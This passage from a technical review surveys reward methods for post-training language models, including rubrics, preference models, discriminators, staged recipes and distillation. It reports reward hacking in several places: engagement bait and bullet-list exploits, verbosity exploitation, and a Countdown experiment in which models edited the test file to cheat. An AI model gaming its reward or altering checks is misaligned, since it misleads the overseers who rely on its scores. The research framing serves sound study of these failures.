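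A rubric without the category labels that set the weights scored 38.8 per cent, against 37.2 for the full rubric. Removing the pitfalls, which penalise mistakes, made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model finds it hard to predict the mistakes another model will make. That is a serious limit, since a rubric can penalise only the mistakes its writer thought of. Using a fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than writing a rubric for each one.

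GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect its biases as a grader. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its science questions are multiple-choice. Training with rubrics beat training on the judge's scores alone by up to 7 per cent in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

Rubrics seem most useful with weak judges. When the researchers varied the size of the judge, the trained models scored between 0.250 and 0.279 with rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 without them, and the improvement was largest with the smallest judge.

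Later work applies rubrics more widely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback from subject experts to train agents.

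### Principles taken from people's comments

A rubric written by a model may leave out what readers care about. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, which starts instead from people's written comments on answers. If a reader complains that a program gives the right result but is hard to follow, the comment yields two principles with yes/no labels, accuracy (yes) and readability (no).

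The reward model receives an answer and one principle, and learns to predict whether the answer satisfies the principle. It can therefore learn that a goldfish poem was optimistic but too long, whereas a Bradley–Terry model learns only that the poem lost to another. A user can later choose which of these qualities the model should score.

Wang and colleagues report that such reward models beat Bradley–Terry models trained on matched data. Their reward models scored 86.2 per cent on RM-Bench and 81.4 per cent on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model judges answers. Qwen3-32B, trained with this reward, matched or exceeded o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on three chat benchmarks at less than 5 per cent of the inference cost. The chat results are weaker evidence for the reward, because the three chat models differ in much more than how their developers scored answers.

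Comments cover only what a reader noticed. If a fluent answer contains a false date and the reader misses it, the label for accuracy will be "yes", and the reward model will learn from a wrong label. A yes/no label also can't show that one poem is more optimistic than another when both are optimistic enough. Someone still has to choose which principles to reward in training, much as the writer of a rubric chooses its criteria.

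### A judge trained on the model's own answers

RLLM, a method from Aggarwal and colleagues, uses no written criteria. It first trains a language model as a judge with verifiable rewards, using cases in which a program can score the judge's verdicts. The judge then reasons about several answers to the same prompt and compares them, and these comparisons become the reward for the model being trained.

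The judge learns on-policy, from answers by the model it will later grade. A judge trained only on other models' answers may miss this model's typical mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues found that on-policy training produced a better judge than off-policy training. The on-policy judge also beat judges that were only prompted, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

The RLLM paper reports that its method outperformed both an ordinary reward model and a rule-based verifier on mathematics and physics, and that it also worked on instruction following, where no answer key exists. The paper treats rubrics as a special case, because a judge that reasons can work out suitable criteria for itself. This avoids the gaps in a written list, but developers can't correct a missing criterion by adding a line.

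Verifiable cases can teach a judge to find a wrong sign in an equation, but they provide less evidence that it can recognise a tired metaphor. If every goldfish poem in a group relies on the same image of sunlight in a bowl, comparing them gives the judge no fresher poem to prefer. The model's answers also change during the second stage, so a fixed judge grades answers that are less and less like those it was trained on.

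### Several preference scores instead of one

No single score can represent circular preferences, since A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, use a preference model that can. It represents each answer by k pairs of numbers, each of which is a point in a plane. In plane l, answer i beats answer j by

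$$s_l(i,j) = v_i^{(2l)} v_j^{(2l-1)} - v_i^{(2l-1)} v_j^{(2l)}$$

where the v's are the answers' coordinates. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of the score. With one plane, three answers can lie at equal distances around a circle. Each then beats the next by 0.87, which gives a predicted win rate of 70 per cent for A over B, B over C and C over A.

The planes also separate different aspects of quality. Umer and colleagues found that three planes roughly corresponded to helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. The model learned these aspects from an existing collection of preference pairs, without anyone defining them in advance.

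General preference reinforcement learning (GPRL) calculates a separate GRPO advantage in each plane. It averages how far an answer beats the others in its group, rescales the results so that every plane has the same spread, and adds them up with weights that depend on the prompt:

$$\hat{A}_i = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l \hat{A}_{l,i}$$

Suppose there are three planes with equal weights. A padded answer has advantages of +2.0, −0.8 and −0.8, while a balanced one has 0, +0.5 and +0.5. The balanced answer has the higher total, 1.0 compared with 0.4. If the raw scores in the first plane were spread five times as widely and GPRL didn't rescale them, the padded answer would have the higher total, 8.4 compared with 1.0.

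Rescaling doesn't protect against every answer that exploits one aspect. If the padded answer lost only 0.3 in each of the other planes, its total would be 1.4 and it would still win. Umer and colleagues prove that GPRL rejects an exploiting answer if its losses on the other aspects outweigh its gain. They compare GPRL only with single scores that already prefer the exploiting answer, but a well-weighted single score could prefer the balanced answer too.

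During training, a controller measures how much the answers vary in each plane. If the variation becomes concentrated in one plane, as might happen when a model learns to exploit verbosity to gain reward, the controller lowers that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three passes through the prompts. The length-controlled rate corrects for the test judge's preference for long answers.

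| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ordinary reward model | 41.9% | 40.5% |
| GPRL | 56.5% | 48.3% |

GPRL leads by 14.6 points with the correction for length and 7.8 without it. An earlier method based on the same kind of preference model matched GPRL's raw rate of 48.3 per cent, but its answers were about 60 per cent longer. GPRL's main advantage over that method is therefore its shorter answers.

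A version with one plane scored 44.2 per cent after correction for length, so most of the gain came from using three planes. The controller added 3.7 points after three passes and 8.7 after five. Umer and colleagues note that GRPO with the ordinary reward model peaked before the third pass and then got worse. Stopping that run earlier would have made the gap smaller.

GPRL can't recover a quality that the preference model doesn't represent. Rescaling can also make a bad plane more influential, because it gives a plane in which the answers barely differ the same spread as one in which they differ a lot. If those small differences are mostly error, training will reinforce the error. The results come from one starting model and one preference dataset, so they don't show that three planes would suit other data.

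### Reasoning before an open-ended answer

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The model writes its reasoning before its answer, much as people often plan an essay before writing it, and an ordinary preference-based reward model scores only the answer.

For each model trained this way, Bhaskar and colleagues trained another with the same prompts and reward but no reasoning, which helps isolate the effect of reasoning. Both versions began with SFT on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed by GRPO on about 7,500 requests from real users. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and the others from 0 to 100.

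| Test | Reasoning, before GRPO | GRPO, no reasoning | GRPO, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (chat) | 14.3 | 42.0 | 50.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 34.5 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (chat) | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| Creative writing | 78.7 | 83.6 | 84.3 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 24.8 | 21.1 | 22.1 |
| MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | 70.6 | 71.7 | 70.0 |

Reasoning clearly helped on the chat tests but made little difference to creative writing and slightly lowered the knowledge score. The loss was larger when training started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, which scored 72.8 on MMLU-Redux without reasoning and 67.3 with it. Human raters also preferred one reasoning model's WildBench answers to those of its non-reasoning counterpart, so the chat gains don't come just from using a model as the judge.

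Reasoning learned from mathematics doesn't give the same benefit. A Llama model of the same size, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, averaged 19.9 on the chat and writing tests, while the RLMT model from the same base averaged 46.8. The choice of prompts also mattered. With a random sample of Tülu 3's prompts, which included many mathematics problems and attempts to elicit harmful answers, the average chat score was 25.5 instead of 35.4.

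Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare the model's reasoning before and after training. Before training, the model tended to write an outline and follow it in order. Afterwards, it listed the user's requirements first, grouped related ideas and returned to earlier parts of the plan to revise them. The reward model did not score these habits directly, so they probably became more common because they led to answers that it gave higher scores.

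Most of the benefit disappeared with a weak reward model. The model trained from the Llama base had an average chat score of 14.8 with ArmoRM, an older reward model, and 39.0 with a stronger one. But with the stronger reward model, the MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.1 after SFT to 47.7, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that a strong reward model can also preserve other abilities.

Reasoning also made reward hacking subtler. Models without it exploited surface features such as bullet lists, while models with it used less obvious tricks, including engagement bait, which encourages the user to keep the conversation going. More reasoning can help a model find better answers, but also less obvious weaknesses in the score.

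### Code for some instructions and a judge for others

Many requests contain one part that a program can check and another that it can't. If a user asks for a lowercase description of the ocean in the voice of an old sailor, code can check the case and a model judge can assess the voice.

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) split the constraints in about 22,000 instructions between code checks and a language model judge. To avoid impossible combinations of constraints, they started with existing answers and had a language model describe constraints that each answer already met. Another model wrote code to check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B judged everything else, such as style and content.

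The reward is the average of two pass/fail scores, one for all the constraints checked by code and one for all those left to the judge. If an instruction asks for a lowercase description in a sailor's voice, a response that meets only one of these constraints gets 0.5. The reward is coarse, since the average instruction has 6.2 constraints and breaking one of those checked by code lowers the reward as much as breaking all of them.

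In a preliminary test, code was much better at finding violations of the first kind, and QwQ-32B at finding violations of the second. The table shows the results when Peng and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 with the combined reward. The last column shows the finished Tülu 3 model, which was trained with DPO and RLVR instead.

| Test | SFT version | With the combined reward | Finished Tülu 3 |
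|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Multi-IF, third turn (instructions) | 40.3 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| FollowBench (instructions) | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 7.9 | 22.0 | 39.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 78.8 | 83.4 | 88.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 36.4 | 36.0 | 35.9 |

The training instructions were all in English and asked for a single reply, but the model also improved on Multi-IF, which tests multi-turn conversations in several languages. Other abilities mostly held steady or improved. But a small DeepSeek-R1 model trained with the same reward lost 1.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on Omni-MATH, so the claim that general abilities were unaffected is a little too strong.

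With rewards for stated constraints, the AlpacaEval 2 score nearly tripled but remained far below that of the finished Tülu 3, whose training included preference pairs. Rewarding stated constraints is limited because users rarely write down that they want an answer to be interesting or well judged.

A small model can serve as the judge. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on QwQ-32B's judgments of answers to about 130,000 instructions, and using it as the judge gave similar results. It probably reproduced the larger judge's standards and mistakes.

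### A discriminator trained on human examples

Some qualities are easier to show than to describe. A programmer who asks for a bug fix usually wants a small change, but unit tests give full marks to a complete rewrite that passes. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell human examples from the model's answers. The reward is

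$$R(x,y) = c(x,y) \times D(x,y)$$

where c is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from the human examples. A fix that fails its tests earns nothing, however human it looks. A passing fix earns 0.8 if it looks human and 0.2 if it doesn't.

The discriminator keeps training as the model changes. If it does its job perfectly, then for any feature z that it can see,

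$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

where ρ(z) is how often the feature appears in human examples and π(z) is how often it appears in the model's answers. Suppose tone is the only visible feature, 10 per cent of human stories are ominous and 50 per cent of the model's stories are. An ominous story then gets a D of 0.17, and any other story gets 0.64. An ominous story would have to pass the check almost four times as often to earn the same average reward. Once the model's proportions match the human ones, D is 0.5 for both and the pressure disappears.

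For the bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator on about 22,000 human fixes to competition programs. The combined reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about as much as RLVR did. They measured edit size as the number of tokens a fix inserted or deleted. With the discriminator, edit sizes closely matched those of human fixes. The RLVR model made far larger edits and tended to rewrite programs from scratch, although it was prompted not to. SFT on the human fixes led to small edits but improved accuracy little.

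Stories have no programmatic pass/fail check, so a model judge compared each generated story with one written by a person. Training with both this judge and a discriminator raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent, as measured by GPT-5.5, which took no part in the training. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of those stories were ominous, compared with 10 per cent of the human stories, and 30 per cent were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human stories. Adding the discriminator therefore lowered the win rate slightly but kept the stories much more varied.

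When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied mainly on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Damani and colleagues got better results by having another model summarise each story's plot, characters, coherence and style, and giving the discriminator only the summary. With this change, the developer again has to choose which qualities to reward, because the discriminator can't use a feature that the summary leaves out.

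The third experiment used a verifier that the model could cheat. The task was the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, but the model also had to return the file containing the test, which it could change. With RLVR, the model cheated in more than 96 per cent of its answers, even with a KL penalty. With the discriminator, it cheated in 1 per cent, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

The examples here came from o4-mini rather than people, and 10 per cent of them contained cheating. The model cheated less often than that, which the theory of matching proportions doesn't explain. Cheating rose briefly early in training and then fell, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it once it became common.

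Multiplying the two scores mattered in this experiment. If the reward were c + D, a cheating answer that the discriminator recognised would still earn about 1 point, as much as the most human-looking failure. In bug fixing, adding the scores worked about as well, because the discriminator already favoured small edits, which didn't conflict with passing the tests.

This kind of training is unstable because the model and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other. The researchers updated the discriminator only when its accuracy was below 80 per cent and mixed older answers into its training data. The method also trains the model to copy whatever the examples have in common. The human stories were highly upvoted Reddit posts, so the standard for human writing in this experiment partly reflects what is popular on Reddit.

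### More tasks, but new gaps

These methods extend reinforcement learning to medicine, ordinary conversation and fiction, where a programmatic verifier alone would be of little use. But they need other scarce material. Rubrics worked better with reference answers, RLBFF needs written comments, and a discriminator needs good examples. A developer training a model to give legal advice in a language with few published cases may have none of these.

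A test can also miss the blind spots of the judge used in training if it uses a similar judge. The better-supported results have an independent check, such as the multiple-choice questions in the rubric experiment, the human ratings for RLMT or the true accuracy in the arithmetic task. Most of the chat scores lack such a check, so they are good evidence that a method produces answers that model judges rate highly, but weaker evidence that people would prefer those answers.

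Variety is the hardest quality to capture in a rubric. A rubric for a poem might require that it mention a goldfish, have an optimistic tone, rhyme consistently and run to no more than eight lines. A model could meet all four criteria with the same poem every time. Adding "original" to the rubric wouldn't help much, because a judge that reads only one poem can't compare it with the others the model has written.

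The discriminator can discourage this repetition because it scores a feature lower as the model uses it more often. But it can only steer the model towards the range found in its examples. It would tend to give a low score to a poem unlike any of them, even if the poem were better than all of them.

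## Combining reward signals in one training programme

A chat assistant has to solve equations, write poems and keep to a word limit, and no single reward scores all three well. Developers can train a model in stages, each with a different reward, mix every kind of prompt in one run, replay general tasks during specialised training, or train separate specialists and merge them into one model. Large post-training recipes often combine several of these.

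### Reasoning first and preferences last

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports test scores for each stage of a recipe that uses preference rewards only in the last stage. DeepSeek first ran SFT on thousands of conversational examples, which produced a checkpoint called Dev1. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with programmatic checks and a reward for language consistency, turned Dev1 into Dev2. DeepSeek then sampled new answers, kept the good ones and ran SFT again on a mixture of reasoning and other material, which produced Dev3. A last stage of reinforcement learning, with both programmatic and preference rewards, produced R1.

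The table also includes R1-Zero, the separate model that DeepSeek trained with programmatic rewards alone. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
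| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

Between Dev1 and Dev2, when no reward model scored the answers, the AIME score rose by 15 points, while AlpacaEval 2 rose by only 6 and Arena-Hard fell by 4. The last stage mainly improved chat. It added 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 17 on Arena-Hard, but less than 2 on AIME.

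In the last stage of training, DeepSeek chose the reward according to the type of prompt. Programs scored mathematics, code and logic. One reward model scored how helpful the final answer was, and another checked the whole response, including the reasoning, for safety. DeepSeek did not use reward models on reasoning problems because it had found that language models learn to exploit reward models in large-scale training.

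The last stage took 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the final 400 because it had found that longer training against these rewards could lead to reward hacking. Keeping this period short limits this risk but does not make the rewards reliable under longer training.

The chat gains may be smaller than they look. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged using Arena-Hard's prompt format. R1 could have learned what a judge with those instructions prefers, which is also what Arena-Hard measures. DeepSeek did match the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, so a simple preference for long answers is a less likely explanation for the gains.

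R1 also never regained R1-Zero's scores on CNMO and GPQA Diamond. Guo and colleagues attribute the initial drop in reasoning to the small number of conversational examples in the first SFT stage. The later stages reversed this drop on AIME but not on the other two tests.

### Preferences first and verifiers afterwards

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia recipe that follows SFT with five stages of GRPO without a KL penalty. The first stage uses preference rewards from a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and the later stages use checks on instruction following, mathematics, programming and software repair. The table follows the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model through these stages.

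| Test | SFT | Preferences | Instructions | Mathematics | Code | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |

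The preference stage raised the LiveCodeBench score by 10.6 points, although the developers had removed mathematics and competitive programming from that stage's prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which lets the model finish more problems within the response length limit. The reward model gave low scores to unfinished responses, so the preference reward also discouraged rambling.

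The same stage cut the IFEval score by 20.8 points. Its prompts resembled those in IFEval, and the qualities the reward model scored highly could conflict with strict instructions. For example, a reward model might score a rich eight-line poem above a plain four-line one, even though the user asked for four lines. The instruction stage more than reversed this loss but lowered the ArenaHard score by 3.6 points.

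A verifier alone would probably have lowered it further, since it ignores how well an answer is written. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the two signals in the instruction stage:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \sigma(z_i) & \text{if answer } i \text{ follows the instructions} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here z_i is the reward model's score for answer i, rescaled within the group to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that follows the instructions gets a reward of 1.73 if its z is +1 and 1.27 if its z is −1. An answer that breaks the instructions gets a reward of 0, however well written it is.

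This rule protects instruction following, but it doesn't remove the weaknesses of the preference score. Once all eight answers in a group follow the instructions, the reward model's preference score alone determines which answers are reinforced, as in ordinary RLHF. GRPO also rescales small differences in that score to the same size as large ones.

Nvidia kept the two signals further apart in a model that can answer with or without reasoning. It trained both modes on preferences but used the instruction verifier only on answers without reasoning. IFEval rose from 50.1 to 90.4, and ArenaHard fell by 2.1 points. Wang and colleagues measured ArenaHard in the reasoning mode, which the verifier stage did not train directly, so the comparison with the other model isn't quite fair.

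A minor reward can also interfere with the main one. In the mathematics stage, Nvidia gave responses that mixed languages a score of −1, but the same penalty in the programming stage made the model worse at coding. If all eight programs in a group fail and two of the responses mix languages, the other six score 0 and each get an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces wrong programs. Nvidia changed the score for mixing languages to 0, the same as for a wrong program, so such a group causes no update.

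### How much the order of stages matters

DeepSeek and Nvidia used reward signals in nearly opposite orders, and both companies' models improved at chat and reasoning. Nvidia also tried other arrangements. Wang and colleagues report that training with instruction-following checks before training on preferences gave much worse results, though they give no scores. Skipping the instruction stage between preferences and mathematics made little difference to the results of mathematics training.

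Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, tested the effect of subject order more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 15 passes over 5,000 problems per subject, all with definite answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subject only (separate models) | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3 | 40.8 | – |
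| Science, then mathematics | 77.8 | 25.4 | – |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Training on mathematics before science gave good results in both subjects. The reverse order reduced science accuracy by 13 points compared with training on science alone. Part of this drop may be due to the answer format. The science test, GPQA, is multiple choice, but the mathematics problems don't offer options, so training on them last could have made the model less likely to choose one. The model trained in this order scored about 25 per cent on GPQA, roughly what random guessing among four options would score, and the base model scored only about 10 per cent.

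In the worst sequence, the model trained on logic last but scored only 63.8 per cent on it, compared with 88.1 per cent when it trained on logic alone. Forgetting can't explain this fall because no other training followed logic, so something in the earlier stages must have made logic harder to learn. The model may have settled into fixed ways of answering, which would have left GRPO with few groups of mixed right and wrong answers to learn from.

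Of the three-subject runs, the one that mixed the subjects had the best average, 71.9 per cent, against 69.3 for the better sequence and 56.3 for the worse one. The better sequence beat the mixed run only in mathematics. The results come from one small model, and every reward was a correctness check. They show that order can matter even when the kind of reward stays the same, but they don't settle whether training on preferences should come before or after training with verifiers.

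Nvidia's scores suggest that rewards conflict most when they apply to similar prompts, as the preference reward and the instruction checks did. Reinforcement learning tends to preserve earlier abilities, but Wang and colleagues still kept the prompts of different stages as separate as possible. In an early experiment, leaving mathematics problems in the preference stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2 per cent.

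### Several rewards in one run

A mixed run trains the model on every task throughout, so there is no need to choose an order. The simplest approach is to give each prompt its own reward, as in R1's last stage. GRPO rescales scores within the group of answers to each prompt, so a reward model that gives scores from −20 to 20 doesn't outweigh a pass/fail verifier on another prompt.

The scale of each reward matters when several apply to the same answer. If a developer adds a verifier's 0 or 1 to a preference score that varies by 5 points, the preference score will usually determine the ranking. Nvidia's formula therefore limits the reward model's contribution to less than 1 point.

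Mixed runs are also slower. Comparing two numbers is almost instant, but running code against a set of tests takes much longer, and the whole batch may have to wait for it. Even with programming problems alone, Nvidia's system took 1,172 seconds to check one batch before the developers reorganised the work, and 416 seconds afterwards.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's next model on tasks together if the tasks interfered little with one another and their answers had a similar format and took about as long to check. They kept separate stages for the rest.

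MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a public model that takes images and text as input, is an encouraging example of combining preference and verifiable rewards. Phan and colleagues found that its scores on tests of perception and robustness stayed close to those of its SFT version, while other public reasoning models generally did worse than the models they were trained from. Phan and colleagues suspect that the mixture of rewards helped, but MiMo's developers had not disclosed how they weighted the different tasks.

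### Replay and changing weights

In the experiments by Phan and colleagues, replaying general tasks kept Qwen2.5-VL-7B from getting worse at finding objects in images. But drawing equally from every data source left fewer reasoning problems in each batch, and the model gained less on reasoning. Their method, RECAP, uses the same sampling but changes how much each objective counts during training.

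| Test | Reasoning only | Replay, equal weights | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (finding objects) | 57.6 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| MathVerse (visual mathematics) | 40.7 | 36.1 | 40.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 33.9 | 31.9 | 34.2 |
| VizWiz (questions about photographs) | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| Average of nine tests | 52.9 | 51.6 | 54.7 |

On average, replay with equal weights did slightly worse than training on reasoning alone. RECAP protected object-finding without this loss.

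For each objective k, such as correct answers or the required format, RECAP records the average loss over the last W steps, μ_k, and over the W steps before those, μ̃_k. It also measures how much the loss fluctuates over both periods, σ_k. From these it calculates

$$c_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad i_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \tilde\mu_k}, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{K\, e^{(c_k + i_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(c_j + i_j)/T}}$$

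K is the number of objectives, and λ_k is the weight that multiplies the loss of objective k. The weights average 1. A c above 1 means the loss has recently fallen, and a c near 1 means it has levelled off. A high i means the loss is still unstable. T controls how strongly the weights respond, and Phan and colleagues set it to 5.

Format rewards are one example of why a reward's weight should change during training. A model quickly learns to put its answer in the right place, and in this experiment the format reward levelled off after about 50 steps. The model then had little left to learn about format, but a single formatting error in a group of responses could still cause a large update. Such updates change the same parameters that the model uses for reasoning, so it makes sense to lower the format reward's weight once the format is reliable.

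RECAP's formula gives more weight to an objective that is improving fast, because its c is high, and the objective loses this extra weight when progress stops. An objective that has levelled off but still fluctuates keeps some extra weight through i. This differs slightly from Phan and colleagues' description of RECAP as favouring objectives that converge slowly.

The changes in weight can also be small. Late in training, c was near 1 for many objectives, and i was about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy and about 0 for format. With T at 5, accuracy then counted only 6 per cent more than format. The difference could be larger early in training, when an objective with a c of 3 would count about 50 per cent more than one with a c of 1. Small differences may add up over a run, but it is hard to see how they produced a gain of almost 5 points on MathVerse. Repeated runs would show how much of the gain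 was due to chance.

Results from a smaller model support the same conclusion. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B and verifiable rewards alone, RECAP beat MoDoMoDo on five of six tests and tied on the other. MoDoMoDo trains additional models to predict which fixed mixture of data will work best, so RECAP also needed less compute. In the larger experiment, adding replay and changing the weights shortened the model's reasoning from an average of 67 words to 27.

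Replay can protect only the abilities a developer thinks to include. The replayed data contained RefCOCO, a set of exercises in finding a described object, which closely resembles the LISA test. Good results on LISA are therefore weak evidence that RECAP would protect an ability missing from the replayed tasks. Phan and colleagues did not test RECAP with preference rewards. They expect it to work there, but a rule based only on losses might treat a preference score that keeps rising because the model is exploiting it as healthy progress.

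### Training specialists and merging them

A developer can also train a separate model on each reward. One specialist trains on mathematics with a verifier and another on conversation with preferences, and a single student then learns from both. The two rewards do not need a common scale, and the developer can test each specialist before combining them.

Many model reports from 2026 describe multi-teacher on-policy distillation for this last step. The student answers a prompt, and a teacher chosen for that kind of task assigns its own probabilities to each next token in the student's answer. Training then brings the student closer to the teacher. One form of the loss is

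$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{T(x)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where π_θ is the student, π_T(x) is the teacher for prompt x and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer.

Suppose the student is writing about where a goldfish lives and gives "bowl" a probability of 60 per cent and "pond" 40 per cent. The teacher gives them 90 and 10. If the student writes "pond", the log of the teacher's probability divided by the student's is −1.39, and training makes "pond" less likely in that position. For "bowl" the figure is +0.41. The student gets a signal like this at every token, even when all its answers to a problem are wrong and a pass/fail reward would give GRPO no signal.

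The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the method to merge two experts, one in reasoning and agentic tasks and the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation. This split is close to the one between verifiers and preferences. The type of task determines which expert acts as the teacher. *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven specialists and starts the student from a general SFT model. It switches off the verifiers during distillation, so the student learns only from the teachers' probabilities.

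According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), each specialist is best in its own domain but too unbalanced to release alone. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) cautions that averaging the specialists' parameters, or running SFT on one domain after another, often causes a "see-saw effect", in which an improvement in one domain makes another worse. The report's explanation is that averaging disrupts what each specialist has learned, while SFT trains the student on answers unlike its own.

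Distillation may not need to be on-policy. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a comparison in which well-tuned training on fixed answers matched the on-policy method, and merging parameters recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites a similar result for SFT on the specialists' correct answers, provided the specialists had stayed close to the student. If specialists differ only slightly from a shared starting point, these methods, which need less compute, may be good enough.

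Nvidia used distillation to recover performance lost over successive training stages. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the teachers were the best checkpoints for each domain from earlier in the same training programme. The first *Nemotron-Cascade* report had stressed that later stages rarely harm the results of earlier ones. Such losses evidently became common enough to need a remedy as the training tasks grew more numerous and complex.

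The finished model can be compared with Nemotron-3-Nano, which Nvidia trained from the same base model with a different recipe.

| Test | Nemotron-3-Nano | Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 71.5 | 82.9 |
| ArenaHard v2, creative writing | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| BFCL v4 (use of software tools) | 53.8 | 52.9 |
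| WMT24++ (translation from English) | 86.2 | 84.1 |

Programming improved a lot and creative writing scores also rose, while translation and tool use got slightly worse. The comparison is between whole training recipes, which also differ in their SFT data, so distillation may have contributed little to any particular gain or loss.

### What the student fails to learn

*No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that when specialists are merged by distillation, the student can struggle to recover some of their abilities if the specialists come from different training procedures. The student learns only from its own answers, so if its early answers never resemble a specialist's, that specialist's feedback on each token may never expose it to a better approach.

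Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a better starting point for distillation. They first averaged the specialists' parameters, then during distillation added more of any specialist whose domain the student was failing to recover. In a test with five domains, this recovered more of the teachers' abilities on average than starting from a plain parameter average or from SFT. A high test score at the start did not reliably predict successful distillation.

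The student can also lose abilities that no teacher covers. *Branch and Consolidate* notes that learning from new teachers can erode what the student already knew. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia used an earlier checkpoint of the student as the teacher in areas that no specialist covered. This resembles replay, except that replay uses a fixed set of examples, while the earlier checkpoint supplies probabilities for new answers.

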